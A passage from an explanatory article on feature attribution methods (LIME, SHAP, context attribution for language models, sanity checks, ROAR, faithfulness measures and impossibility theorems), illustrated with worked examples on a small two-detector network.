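Each input's score is therefore w/(1 + w). With w = 1, every combination counts equally and the scores are (0.5, 0.5). With w = 0.1 (a kernel width of about 0.66 if D is Euclidean distance), they drop to about (0.09, 0.09). As w approaches 0, they approach occlusion's (0, 0), because the one combination in which the alarm is silent has less and less influence on the fit.

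Both widths are valid. A narrow kernel describes what happens if one detector fails, and a wide one also accounts for both failing. A user who keeps the default width may not know which of these the scores measure. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) finds that the choice of kernel, even among reasonable ones, significantly changes how non-linear effects are divided among features.

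The linear model can also fit badly. With w = 1, it predicts 0.25 at (0, 0) and 1.25 at (1, 1), where the true outputs are 0 and 1. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the samples and showing it to the user. They also note that the chosen parts can't express some behaviour. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of superpixels can explain why.

LIME can still reveal serious faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME attributed the predictions to words such as "Posting", which is part of the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A classifier that relies on such words would probably do badly on text from other sources.

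### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as players and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The formula amounts to adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the output changes when i is added. In the small network with baseline (0, 0), the two orders give (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2). Integrated Gradients gave (1/3, 2/3) for the same input and baseline because it reflects the second detector's greater sensitivity along the path. Shapley values use only the outputs at the four on/off combinations.

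Only the Shapley value has all four of the following properties, which Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, list in a form suited to model explanations:

- *Efficiency:* the game-theory name for completeness.
- *Symmetry:* two features that contribute equally to every combination get equal scores.
- *Nullity:* a feature that never changes v gets 0.
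- *Linearity:* if v is a weighted average of two games, each score is the same weighted average of the scores in those games.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a framework based on a related set of properties. One of them, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of features. Lundberg and Lee showed that among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values satisfy these properties. The theorem takes v as given, so people who agree on every axiom can still disagree about what v should be.

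Exact calculation requires the output for all 2ⁿ combinations. That is about a million for 20 features and far beyond any computer for the pixels of a photograph. One remedy is to sample random orders, at a cost of n + 1 runs for each order. KernelSHAP, the method Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead samples combinations and fits a linear model, as LIME does. It gives a combination with k of the n features present the weight

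π = (n − 1) / (C(n, k)·k·(n − k))

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. For four features, combinations with one or three present have weight 1/4 and those with two present have weight 1/8. The empty and full combinations have infinite weight, so the linear model must match them exactly. In the small network this forces the constant to be 0 and the scores to add up to 1, and the best fit is then (1/2, 1/2). *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats both LIME and KernelSHAP as local linear approximations that differ in how they weight the altered inputs. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer runs than sampling orders to reach similar accuracy.

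Teneggi and colleagues' method, h-Shap, reduces the computation for images by using their layout. It divides the image into quarters, computes the quarters' Shapley values from 16 runs of the model, discards any quarter that scores zero and repeats the process on the rest. If a single pixel is relevant in an image of about a million pixels, this takes at most 160 runs. The results are exact if the image is positive whenever at least one part of it is positive, as with a blood smear that contains an infected cell. This condition fails if the model needs two distant clues together.

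### What takes the place of a missing feature

Few models accept an input with features missing, so v(S) requires values for the absent ones. A fixed baseline such as (0, 0) is one source. When there is a dataset to draw on, Sarpong and Commey distinguish two others:

- Independent replacement draws the absent features from the dataset without regard to the present ones: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_absent)].
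- Conditional replacement draws them only from cases that match the present ones: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Here E stands for the average over the dataset and x_S for the values of the present features. Independent and conditional replacement agree in general only if the features are independent. In lending data, for example, a large loan usually comes with a large monthly repayment. Independent replacement may pair a loan of £200,000 with a monthly repayment of £20. The model's output for this nonexistent customer then affects the scores. Conditional replacement avoids such inputs but has its own problem.

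*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) demonstrates the problem with two features that are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. Its model is f = x₁, which ignores x₂. A second model, 6·x₁ − 5·x₂, therefore gives the same output as f on every real case. At (1, 1) both models output 1, compared with an average of 1/2, so each model's scores must divide the difference of 1/2 between the two features.

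| Model | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| 6·x₁ − 5·x₂ | (3, −5/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |

With conditional replacement, learning either feature reveals the other. Whichever is revealed first raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, so the two features split the credit equally, even in a model that never uses x₂, and both models get the same scores. Independent replacement gives the models different scores, but those for the second model reflect large opposing effects that cancel out on every input the model will receive.

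Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a loan model uses applicants' age. Conditional scores could give age a nonzero score even if the model uses only a correlated feature, such as years at the current address. Independent scores would correctly give age a score of 0, but the auditor might then overlook that the model treats older and younger applicants differently through the address feature.

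Janzing and colleagues argue for independent replacement because attribution concerns the effect of a model's inputs on its output, and setting one input does not change the others, even if they are correlated in the world. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional replacement and used independent replacement as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider independent replacement the correct definition, so they think it is a mistake to try to improve it by estimating the conditional average more accurately. Their argument is strong when the goal is to find which inputs the model uses. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead measures how much a feature matters in total, including its influence on other features. If a longer commute causes people to change jobs more often, the commute gets credit for its direct effect on the prediction and for its effect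 through job changes. To calculate this, the researcher must already know which features influence which.

In *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), Cickovic and Serafino tested how much the independence assumption matters. Their analysis appeared on Bank Underground, a blog for Bank of England staff. They generated two datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, one with independent features and one with mostly weak correlations (median about 0.20). In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted four types of model, including a neural network, and applied SHAP, LIME and two other methods. They then compared the resulting feature rankings with the true weights. They repeated the experiment 500 times.

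The rank correlation was close to 1 for every method when features were independent, but the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when they were correlated. Some runs produced negative correlations. Features among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the top ten.

These results are a good reason not to read attribution scores as a list of what drives an outcome. They are weaker evidence that the scores misdescribe the models, because the test compared the scores with the formula that produced the data. If a fitted model relied on a correlated stand-in for the true driver, a faithful attribution would give the stand-in a high score, and the test would count that as an error. Correlated features can also swap ranks when the model is retrained. Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping correlated features and reporting one score per group. They consider conditional and causal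 versions of SHAP largely impractical for routine work, because these require either the joint distribution of all the features or a reliable causal diagram.

### Tracing an answer to its context

Language models often answer from documents placed in the prompt, and users may want to know which passages an answer came from. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call this problem context attribution in *ContextCite*. They look for the passages that caused the model to produce a statement, which may not be the passages that support it. If the model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, a citation tool may find no source for it, but context attribution should find the misread sentence.

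ContextCite keeps or removes each sentence at random with equal probability and records the probability p that the model would still give its original answer. It converts p to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better. Then it fits the linear model with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many to exactly zero. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 altered prompts were enough. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 coefficients from 32 results, but LASSO can find a good solution if only a few sentences matter, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this was often true.

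Apart from the LASSO penalty, this method is LIME with w = 1. If two sentences state the same fact, it can give each some of the credit, whereas removing them one at a time might give both a score near zero. Text with whole sentences removed also looks more natural than a photograph with a grey patch, although the removal may delete the name that a later "She" refers to.

Running the model 32 extra times per answer is still a lot of computation for a service with many users. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which moves most of this computation to a single training stage. A transformer computes attention weights separately in many units called attention heads. AT2 scores a passage by a weighted sum of the attention it receives from each head. It learns each head's weight in the sum by predicting the effects of random removals on 2,000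 examples. This takes about 64,000 runs, the same as using ContextCite's 32 runs on 2,000 answers. After that, scoring the passages for a new answer takes less than half the time of one run.

In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as methods that use 32 or more removals per answer. Simply averaging attention weights over all heads worked poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Attention weights can therefore predict the effects of removal quite well if someone first uses removals to find out which heads to rely on.

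Other researchers have made leave-one-out faster. *AttriBoT* (2024) can remove large blocks before smaller ones, and can use a smaller model as a stand-in, though smaller stand-ins give less accurate scores. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, go further and prove that the number of model evaluations need not grow with the length of the context. They replace removal with a dial, w, that gradually reduces the attention paid to each passage from full strength at 0 to none at 1. Near w = 0, a series in powers of w approximates the output:

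output(w) ≈ constant + linear terms + quadratic terms + …

Backpropagation gives the linear terms for all passages at once. The algorithm estimates the higher terms for every passage in the same run by differentiating the gradient along random directions. If the higher terms shrink quickly enough, a condition called stability, the number of evaluations depends only on the error the user will accept. Halving that error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm using the same kind of evaluation can improve on this number by more than a constant factor.

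Each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run because it includes these derivatives. The researchers tested a one-billion-parameter model on 12 short passages, and they acknowledge that removing the passages one by one might have been faster. They found that the higher terms shrank over the four orders they measured. It is still unknown whether this holds for much larger models and long documents.

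### Features that work together

A single score for each feature leaves out how features combine. On the four on/off combinations, the small network is equal to

f = z₁ + z₂ − z₁·z₂

The coefficient of −1 on the product shows that the detectors duplicate each other. An alarm that needs both detectors would be f = z₁·z₂, where the coefficient on the product is +1. Both alarms have Shapley values of (1/2, 1/2), so Shapley values cannot show whether either detector alone was enough or both were needed.

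Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since there are over 75 million ways to choose five features from 100. *SPEX* (2025) relies on only a few combinations mattering much. It searches for them with a sparse Fourier transform, which represents the outputs as a sum of a few patterns, each depending on whether an odd or even number of certain features is present. These patterns are less sensitive to noise than products such as z₁·z₂, and the products are easy to calculate from them. SPEX can handle about 1,000 features, but it needs around 20,000 model runs even for 100.

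Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this roughly tenfold. They noticed that when a group of features has a strong joint effect, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In their tests on sentiment analysis and image captions, an average of over 80% of the groups formed by removing one feature from a strong group also had strong effects. Decision trees learn such patterns readily, so ProxySPEX trains an ensemble of trees to imitate the model on altered inputs and extracts the important combinations from them.

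On inputs of up to 512 words or 128 sentences, ProxySPEX predicted the effects of removals about 15% to 25% better than LASSO on average. LASSO stopped improving as the number of runs grew because it could not represent the effects of combinations. The extra accuracy requires many runs, however. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n·log₂(n) altered inputs, which is 1,792 to 7,168 runs for 128 sentences. That may be reasonable for investigating one important answer, but it is far too slow for routine use.

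### When the model already knows the answer

Removing a passage from the input does not remove what the model learned in training, so if a model has already learned that Paris is the capital of France, deleting the sentence that states it will hardly change the answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by fine-tuning three models on a set of cybersecurity documents. They then asked the models 1,987 questions, each with three passages from those documents and three from documents the models had not been trained on.

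Trinh and colleagues used four attribution methods to rank the passages before and after fine-tuning. The overlap between the before and after rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means they are identical. The researchers regard this change as a failure, since a passage contains the same information whether or not the model already knows it. By ContextCite's definition the change can be correct, since a passage the model no longer needs has less effect on its answer. The danger is that someone will take a low score to mean that the passage does not support the answer, and delete evidence a reader would need to check it.

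The same experiments show how much the choice of test matters. The table gives results for Qwen3-32B, the largest of the three models. The first three columns report how well the scores predict the effects of random removals on three standard datasets. The last column combines two measurements on the cybersecurity questions: how much of the context's benefit to accuracy the top-ranked passage provides alone, and how much is lost when that passage is removed.

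| Method | TyDi QA | HotpotQA | CNN/DailyMail | Effect of top passage on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| TracLLM | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| TokenShapley | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

ContextCite leads in the first three columns, but those columns test methods on random removals, and ContextCite works by fitting a linear model to random removals. TracLLM, which combines a search through long contexts with leave-one-out scores, is much better at finding the passage that makes the answer correct. All four methods did poorly when Trinh and colleagues adapted them to tell passages the model had trained on from new ones. The best result on any model was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

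## Tests of whether an attribution reflects the model

Different attribution methods gave the small network's inputs scores of (0, 0), (1/3, 2/3) and (1/2, 1/2) at (1, 1), and each method followed its own definition correctly. The network's formula is simple enough that a reader can work out what each answer means. For a large network, nobody knows the right attribution beforehand, so researchers rely on indirect tests. In some tests they damage the network and check whether the attribution changes, and in others they remove the highest-scoring inputs and measure how the output changes.

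### Randomizing the weights and the labels

An explanation of what a network learned should change if that learning is removed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this requirement into two tests of saliency maps, which display the attributions for an image as a picture.

The first test used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. The researchers replaced its weights with random numbers one block at a time, from the output layer down to the input, in 17 steps. After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. Their main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if the pixels rank in the same order in both maps and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They ran the same test on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and also randomized single layers while leaving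 the others intact.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed along with the weights. Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed, even when every weight was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In the small network, for example, Guided Backpropagation discards the signal of −1 at the ReLU, so it would return (0, 0) even if the detectors' weights of 1 and 2 were replaced by any other pair.

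For a photograph of a bird, the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input still showed the bird's outline after the weights in several blocks had been randomized. But when the comparison included the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so the maps no longer showed which pixels counted for or against the class.

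In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of the digit and clothing datasets and trained new networks to over 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels. A network can reach that accuracy only by memorizing the images, and on new images it does no better than guessing. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so they looked as sensible as before. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input maps changed sign in many places, but the digit remained easy to see.

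Multiplication by the input explains much of this. The black background scores 0 whatever the weights are, so the digit's shape appears in the map even if the gradient is pure noise. The problem with Guided Backpropagation seems instead to be that it partly reconstructs the input image, as Nie and colleagues found in a theoretical analysis cited by Adebayo and colleagues.

Convolutional layers can also produce convincing outlines without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. Even with a random filter, the gradient is constant in a uniform area, where the same ReLUs are active everywhere, and changes at an edge, where the pattern changes. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced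 pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. Someone who judges a map by eye may therefore mistake an object's outline for evidence about the network.

### What a pass or a failure means

A map can also stay the same because the correct map stays the same. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A random network may respond to the digit too, in which case a good method should highlight it for both the trained and random networks. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem because they usually show one centred object.

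Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a different part of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged ones. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images, then trained one network to name the digit and a second to name the shape, each to 99% accuracy. They also placed pairs of small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one determining the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, as did the plain gradient. Its maps differed clearly between trained and random networks and highlighted the relevant object.

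Whether Guided Backpropagation passes the test thus depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld judged their maps by looking at examples, so their experiments don't establish how accurate the method is in general. The experiments do show that one failure isn't enough to rule out a method for every use. A failure still matters for the task being tested, because if trained and random networks produce the same map, nobody can use it to learn what the training did.

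Passing this test is only weak evidence that an attribution reflects the model. A program that seeded a random-number generator with the network's weights and displayed the resulting noise as a heat map would also pass. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the requirement may be too weak to help people choose among existing methods.

The result of the weight test also depends on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applies the test to three networks that find and label objects in photographs. It scores how much the maps changed, up to a maximum of 7, though the scores are subjective and rest on 15 detections. All four attribution methods, two versions of Integrated Gradients and two of Guided Backpropagation, scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0 and 5 with SSD. With Faster R-CNN, both versions of Integrated Gradients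 scored 5 and both versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1. EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so by definition Guided Backpropagation has nothing to filter there and reduces to the plain gradient.

### Deletion and insertion curves

If an attribution ranks pixels correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should quickly lower the probability of the predicted class. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) measures this with a score called deletion. Deletion sets the highest-ranked pixels to a constant value, a few at a time, and records the probability of the original class after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. The reverse test, insertion, starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

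Petsiuk and colleagues restored pixels onto a blurred image because the sharp edges of an oval patch on a plain background could cause the classifier to label it a balloon. They did not use blurring to delete pixels, because a good classifier can often fill in the missing detail of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

Their own attribution method, RISE, multiplies the image by each of thousands of random masks, then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class probability high. The scores below are for a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet photographs.

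| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with a sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE scores best on both deletion and insertion, but it has an advantage because it learns from masked images and both tests use them. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that sharper maps do better on deletion, while more spread-out maps do better on insertion because they bring back useful secondary detail sooner. The paper prefers deletion because the first steps of deletion stay close to the real image, whereas insertion begins far from it.

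Neither curve handles inputs that can replace each other. In the small network, removing either x₁ or x₂ first gives outputs of 1, 1 and 0. Every ranking scores 0.75 on both deletion and insertion. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) also objects that when either of two inputs is enough, the test wrongly treats whichever is removed first as useless.

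### Removing pixels and retraining

A photograph with most of its pixels missing is also an off-distribution input, so a falling curve may show only that the network has never seen such pictures. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there.

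Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), builds this correction in:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by the attribution method.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train five networks from scratch on the altered images and average their test accuracy. A larger drop means a better ranking.

Hooker and colleagues first tested retraining after feature removal on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which removed the 12 useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but when they retrained the model, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

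The table gives results for Food 101, a dataset of food photographs, with 90% of the pixels removed. Accuracy on the unaltered photographs was 84.5%.

| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 69.6% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 75.7% |
| Gradient | 78.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.3% |

Three widely used methods did worse than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, did even worse than the gradient alone. SmoothGrad-Squared differs from SmoothGrad only in squaring each gradient before averaging, but it did much better than everything else in the table.

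Part of the gap comes from the treatment of signs. The ordinary rankings put pixels with large negative scores last, although these pixels may strongly affect the network's output. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the basic methods without averaging, the methods did slightly better than random, so squaring alone explains little of SmoothGrad-Squared's success. They leave the rest unexplained, but noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels scattered across the image. Scattered gaps are easier to fill in from neighbouring pixels, so ROAR may partly measure how compact a map is.

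A later experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, fits this suspicion. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that for Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and a version of SHAP, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did much better. The paper's own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM at first, but about as well once the researchers smoothed its maps.

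ROAR also tests retrained networks, which may not use the same inputs as the original. Suppose a network relies entirely on x₁, and x₂ carries the same information. After x₁ is removed, a retrained network can use x₂ instead and lose no accuracy. As Zhou and colleagues note, ROAR would then count a correct attribution as wrong. A large drop in accuracy is good evidence that the removed pixels were informative, but if accuracy doesn't drop, the ranking may be bad or the remaining pixels may carry the same information.

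### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can avoid these ambiguities by controlling what a network has to learn. Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of easily confused bird species and gave each photograph one of two labels at random, so the birds' appearance could not predict the label. They altered only the photographs with one of the labels, for instance by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its colours. A network that classifies these photographs well must be using the alteration.

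Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way, and 70% of them reached over 95% test accuracy. For those networks, nearly all of the attribution should fall inside the altered region. None of the five methods they tested consistently placed it there. SHAP came closest. When the regions covered 40% of the image on average, it put 69% of its total score inside them, compared with 40% for a random map. They counted attribution to the region as correct even in unaltered photographs, because a network can treat a missing watermark as evidence for the other label.

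Assigning new labels is important because a network may otherwise be able to succeed without using the intended feature. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier dataset in which dogs and birds each had their own type of background, which was supposed to force networks to use the background. A network trained on it could do well using either the animal or the background alone. *AttributionLab* (2023) also describes a network that reached 100% training accuracy using planted objects at the edge of the image while ignoring those in the centre. The paper therefore proposes designing the network's weights by hand as well as the data. This determines which features the network uses, but the networks tested may not resemble trained ones.

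### Shortcuts that nobody told the tester about

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, an engineer checking a medical classifier usually doesn't know where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a shortcut, which was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background, in the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class. In the normal networks used for comparison, fewer than 10% switched.

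When the researchers knew the shortcut and explained predictions on images that contained it, attribution maps highlighted the hospital tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. Some maps also highlighted a shortcut in networks that did not use it, so a bright spot on a hospital tag may not mean that the network relies on the tag.

An engineer who doesn't know about the shortcut may only have X-rays without the tag to explain, and maps of those X-rays cannot highlight the tag. The researchers compared such maps from networks with and without the shortcut, and found that none of the methods could reliably reveal the faulty network.

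They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, a concept-based explanation, a list of influential training images or only the predictions. The instructions for half the groups mentioned possible shortcuts. None of the explanations helped participants detect the faulty classifier without this warning. Only the concept-based explanation helped those who were warned, and only for visible shortcuts.

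*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that this conclusion is too general because some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on that task. Based on their 2022 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues recommend checking for a suspected shortcut by computing attributions on images that contain it, for the class it is supposed to indicate. This can confirm a shortcut only if someone already suspects it.

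### Three measures of faithfulness

Many evaluations reduce faithfulness to one number. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three common measures. Let s(x) be the model's score for its answer, φ a list of attribution scores, and R a rationale, meaning a set of inputs marked as important.

*Infidelity* checks whether the attribution scores predict the effect of changing the input by a random amount I. Lower is better:

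infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

*Sufficiency* measures how much of the score is lost when only the rationale remains. Lower is better:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R kept)

*Comprehensiveness* measures how much is lost when the rationale is removed. Higher is better:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(R removed)

For the small network at (1, 1), f is the score and a missing input is set to 0. For the rationale "x₁ alone", sufficiency is f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 0, the best possible value, because x₁ is enough by itself. Comprehensiveness is f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 0, which indicates that the alarm did not need x₁. These results are consistent because the two scores measure different quantities.

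Which method has the lower infidelity also depends on the chosen distribution of I. If the test removes one detector at a time, the output never changes, so occlusion's scores of (0, 0) have an infidelity of 0 and Integrated Gradients' scores of (1/3, 2/3) have an infidelity of 5/18. If the test removes both detectors together, the output falls by 1, so occlusion has an infidelity of 1 and Integrated Gradients has an infidelity of 0.

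Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of these measures can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Their proof is one example with four on/off features. With all four on, the score is 20, and switching off features 1, 2, 3 and 4 individually lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The score is 1 with only features 1 and 2 on, 7 with only features 2 and 3 on, and 6 with only features 3 and 4 on. Each explanation's rationale is the two features it ranks highest.

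| Attribution scores | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation does best on each measure. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing each individual feature, but its rationale preserves almost none of the score. The function is well behaved, in that switching a feature on never lowers the score.

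One example shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often. Shanklin and colleagues cite Tomsett and colleagues, who applied reliability tests from psychology to measures for saliency maps and found that the measures did not capture the same notion of fidelity. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete without specifying what the explanation is meant to show. A rationale might be meant to show that its features were needed, which removal tests such as deletion examine, or that they were enough, which insertion tests examine. On this view, anyone who reports a faithfulness score should also justify why the measure suits the intended use.

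### How much attribution methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They cared mainly about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared directly.

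Krishna and colleagues defined six measures of agreement based on these concerns and applied them to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. The simplest is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. A stricter one, rank agreement, counts a feature only if it also has the same position in both lists.

The extent of disagreement varied greatly with the data:

- *Tables.* The researchers trained a network on seven features of criminal defendants to predict a risk label. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative on multiple cases.
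- *Text.* For a news classifier, they compared the top 11 words. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs, so fewer than one word in ten held the same position in both lists.
- *Images.* LIME and KernelSHAP, which score patches of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had one of 0.001.

Some of the disagreement between methods follows from their formulas. On the tabular data, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, while the second measures how much each feature contributes to the output, so they can differ without either being wrong. The image results suggest that the size of the scored units also matters, since two methods can favour the same object but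 rank its thousands of pixels differently.

People who have to act on attributions often have no sound way to choose between conflicting ones. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or said they had no way to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods give explanations that agree. However, this changes the model, and two methods that agree can still both be misleading.

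The news classifier was a recurrent network, a type older than transformers, so its figures may not apply to current language models. In later work on transformers, including comparisons by You and colleagues on BERT and by Trinh and colleagues on Qwen3-32B, the method that looks best still depends on the test.

Researchers can also plant shortcuts in text. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Bastings and colleagues (2021) found that an attribution method's success depended on the task, the shortcut and other properties of the dataset. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) uses two established methods, Integrated Gradients and LIME, to find shortcut words in transformer classifiers, and adds a third. The new method selects the attention heads that shift the difference between two logits by more than a set threshold, then traces their computations back to individual words.

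## Proved limits on what attributions reveal

Several theorems rule out conclusions that people often draw from attribution scores. Theorems can cover every network of a given kind, while experiments show only how attribution methods behave on the networks tested.

One such conclusion is that a positive score means increasing that input slightly would raise the output. The three functions below all output 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives all three the same scores at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0).

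| Function | Scores | Slopes at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + 2·x₂), the small network | (1/3, 2/3) | (0, 0) |
| (x₁ + 2·x₂)/3 | (1/3, 2/3) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| h(x₁) + 2·h(x₂), where h(u) = min(u, 4/3 − u) | (1/3, 2/3) | (−1, −2) |

If these models are smoke alarms, slightly more smoke leaves the small network's alarm unchanged, makes the linear model's louder and makes the last model's quieter. Someone who sees only the attribution scores can't tell which alarm they have.

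### The theorem on complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this ambiguity is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness is measured here from the model's average output on the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with independent replacement have both properties.

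Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when feature j moves by up to δ from its current value and the other features stay fixed. The user has two candidate behaviours in mind, such as "rises" and "falls", and a test that picks one of them from the attribution scores alone. The test may include a random element. Its specificity is the probability that it correctly reports "rises", taken for the worst case among all models that rise. Its sensitivity is the same probability for "falls". The theorem states that

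specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5. A test that always answers "falls" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No test based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a better combination than these.

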